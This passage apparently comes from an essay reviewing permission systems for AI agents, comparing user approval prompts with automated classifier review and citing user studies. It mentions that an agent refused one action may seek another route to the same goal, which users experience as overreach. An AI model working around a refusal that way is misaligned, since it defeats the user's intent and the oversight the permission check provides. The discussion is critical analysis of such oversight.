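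The argument is convincing for users who had stopped reading the prompts, but it doesn't answer every objection, and most of the numbers come from the company that sells the product. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner, which found that current systems often make users choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review. If the classifier allows the agent's reply on issue 14, Ana gets no prompt and may not know there was a decision to make. A refusal can also cause problems, because the agent then looks for another way to do the same thing. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* could see this as overreach when they had meant to reject the action's purpose, not just one way of achieving it.
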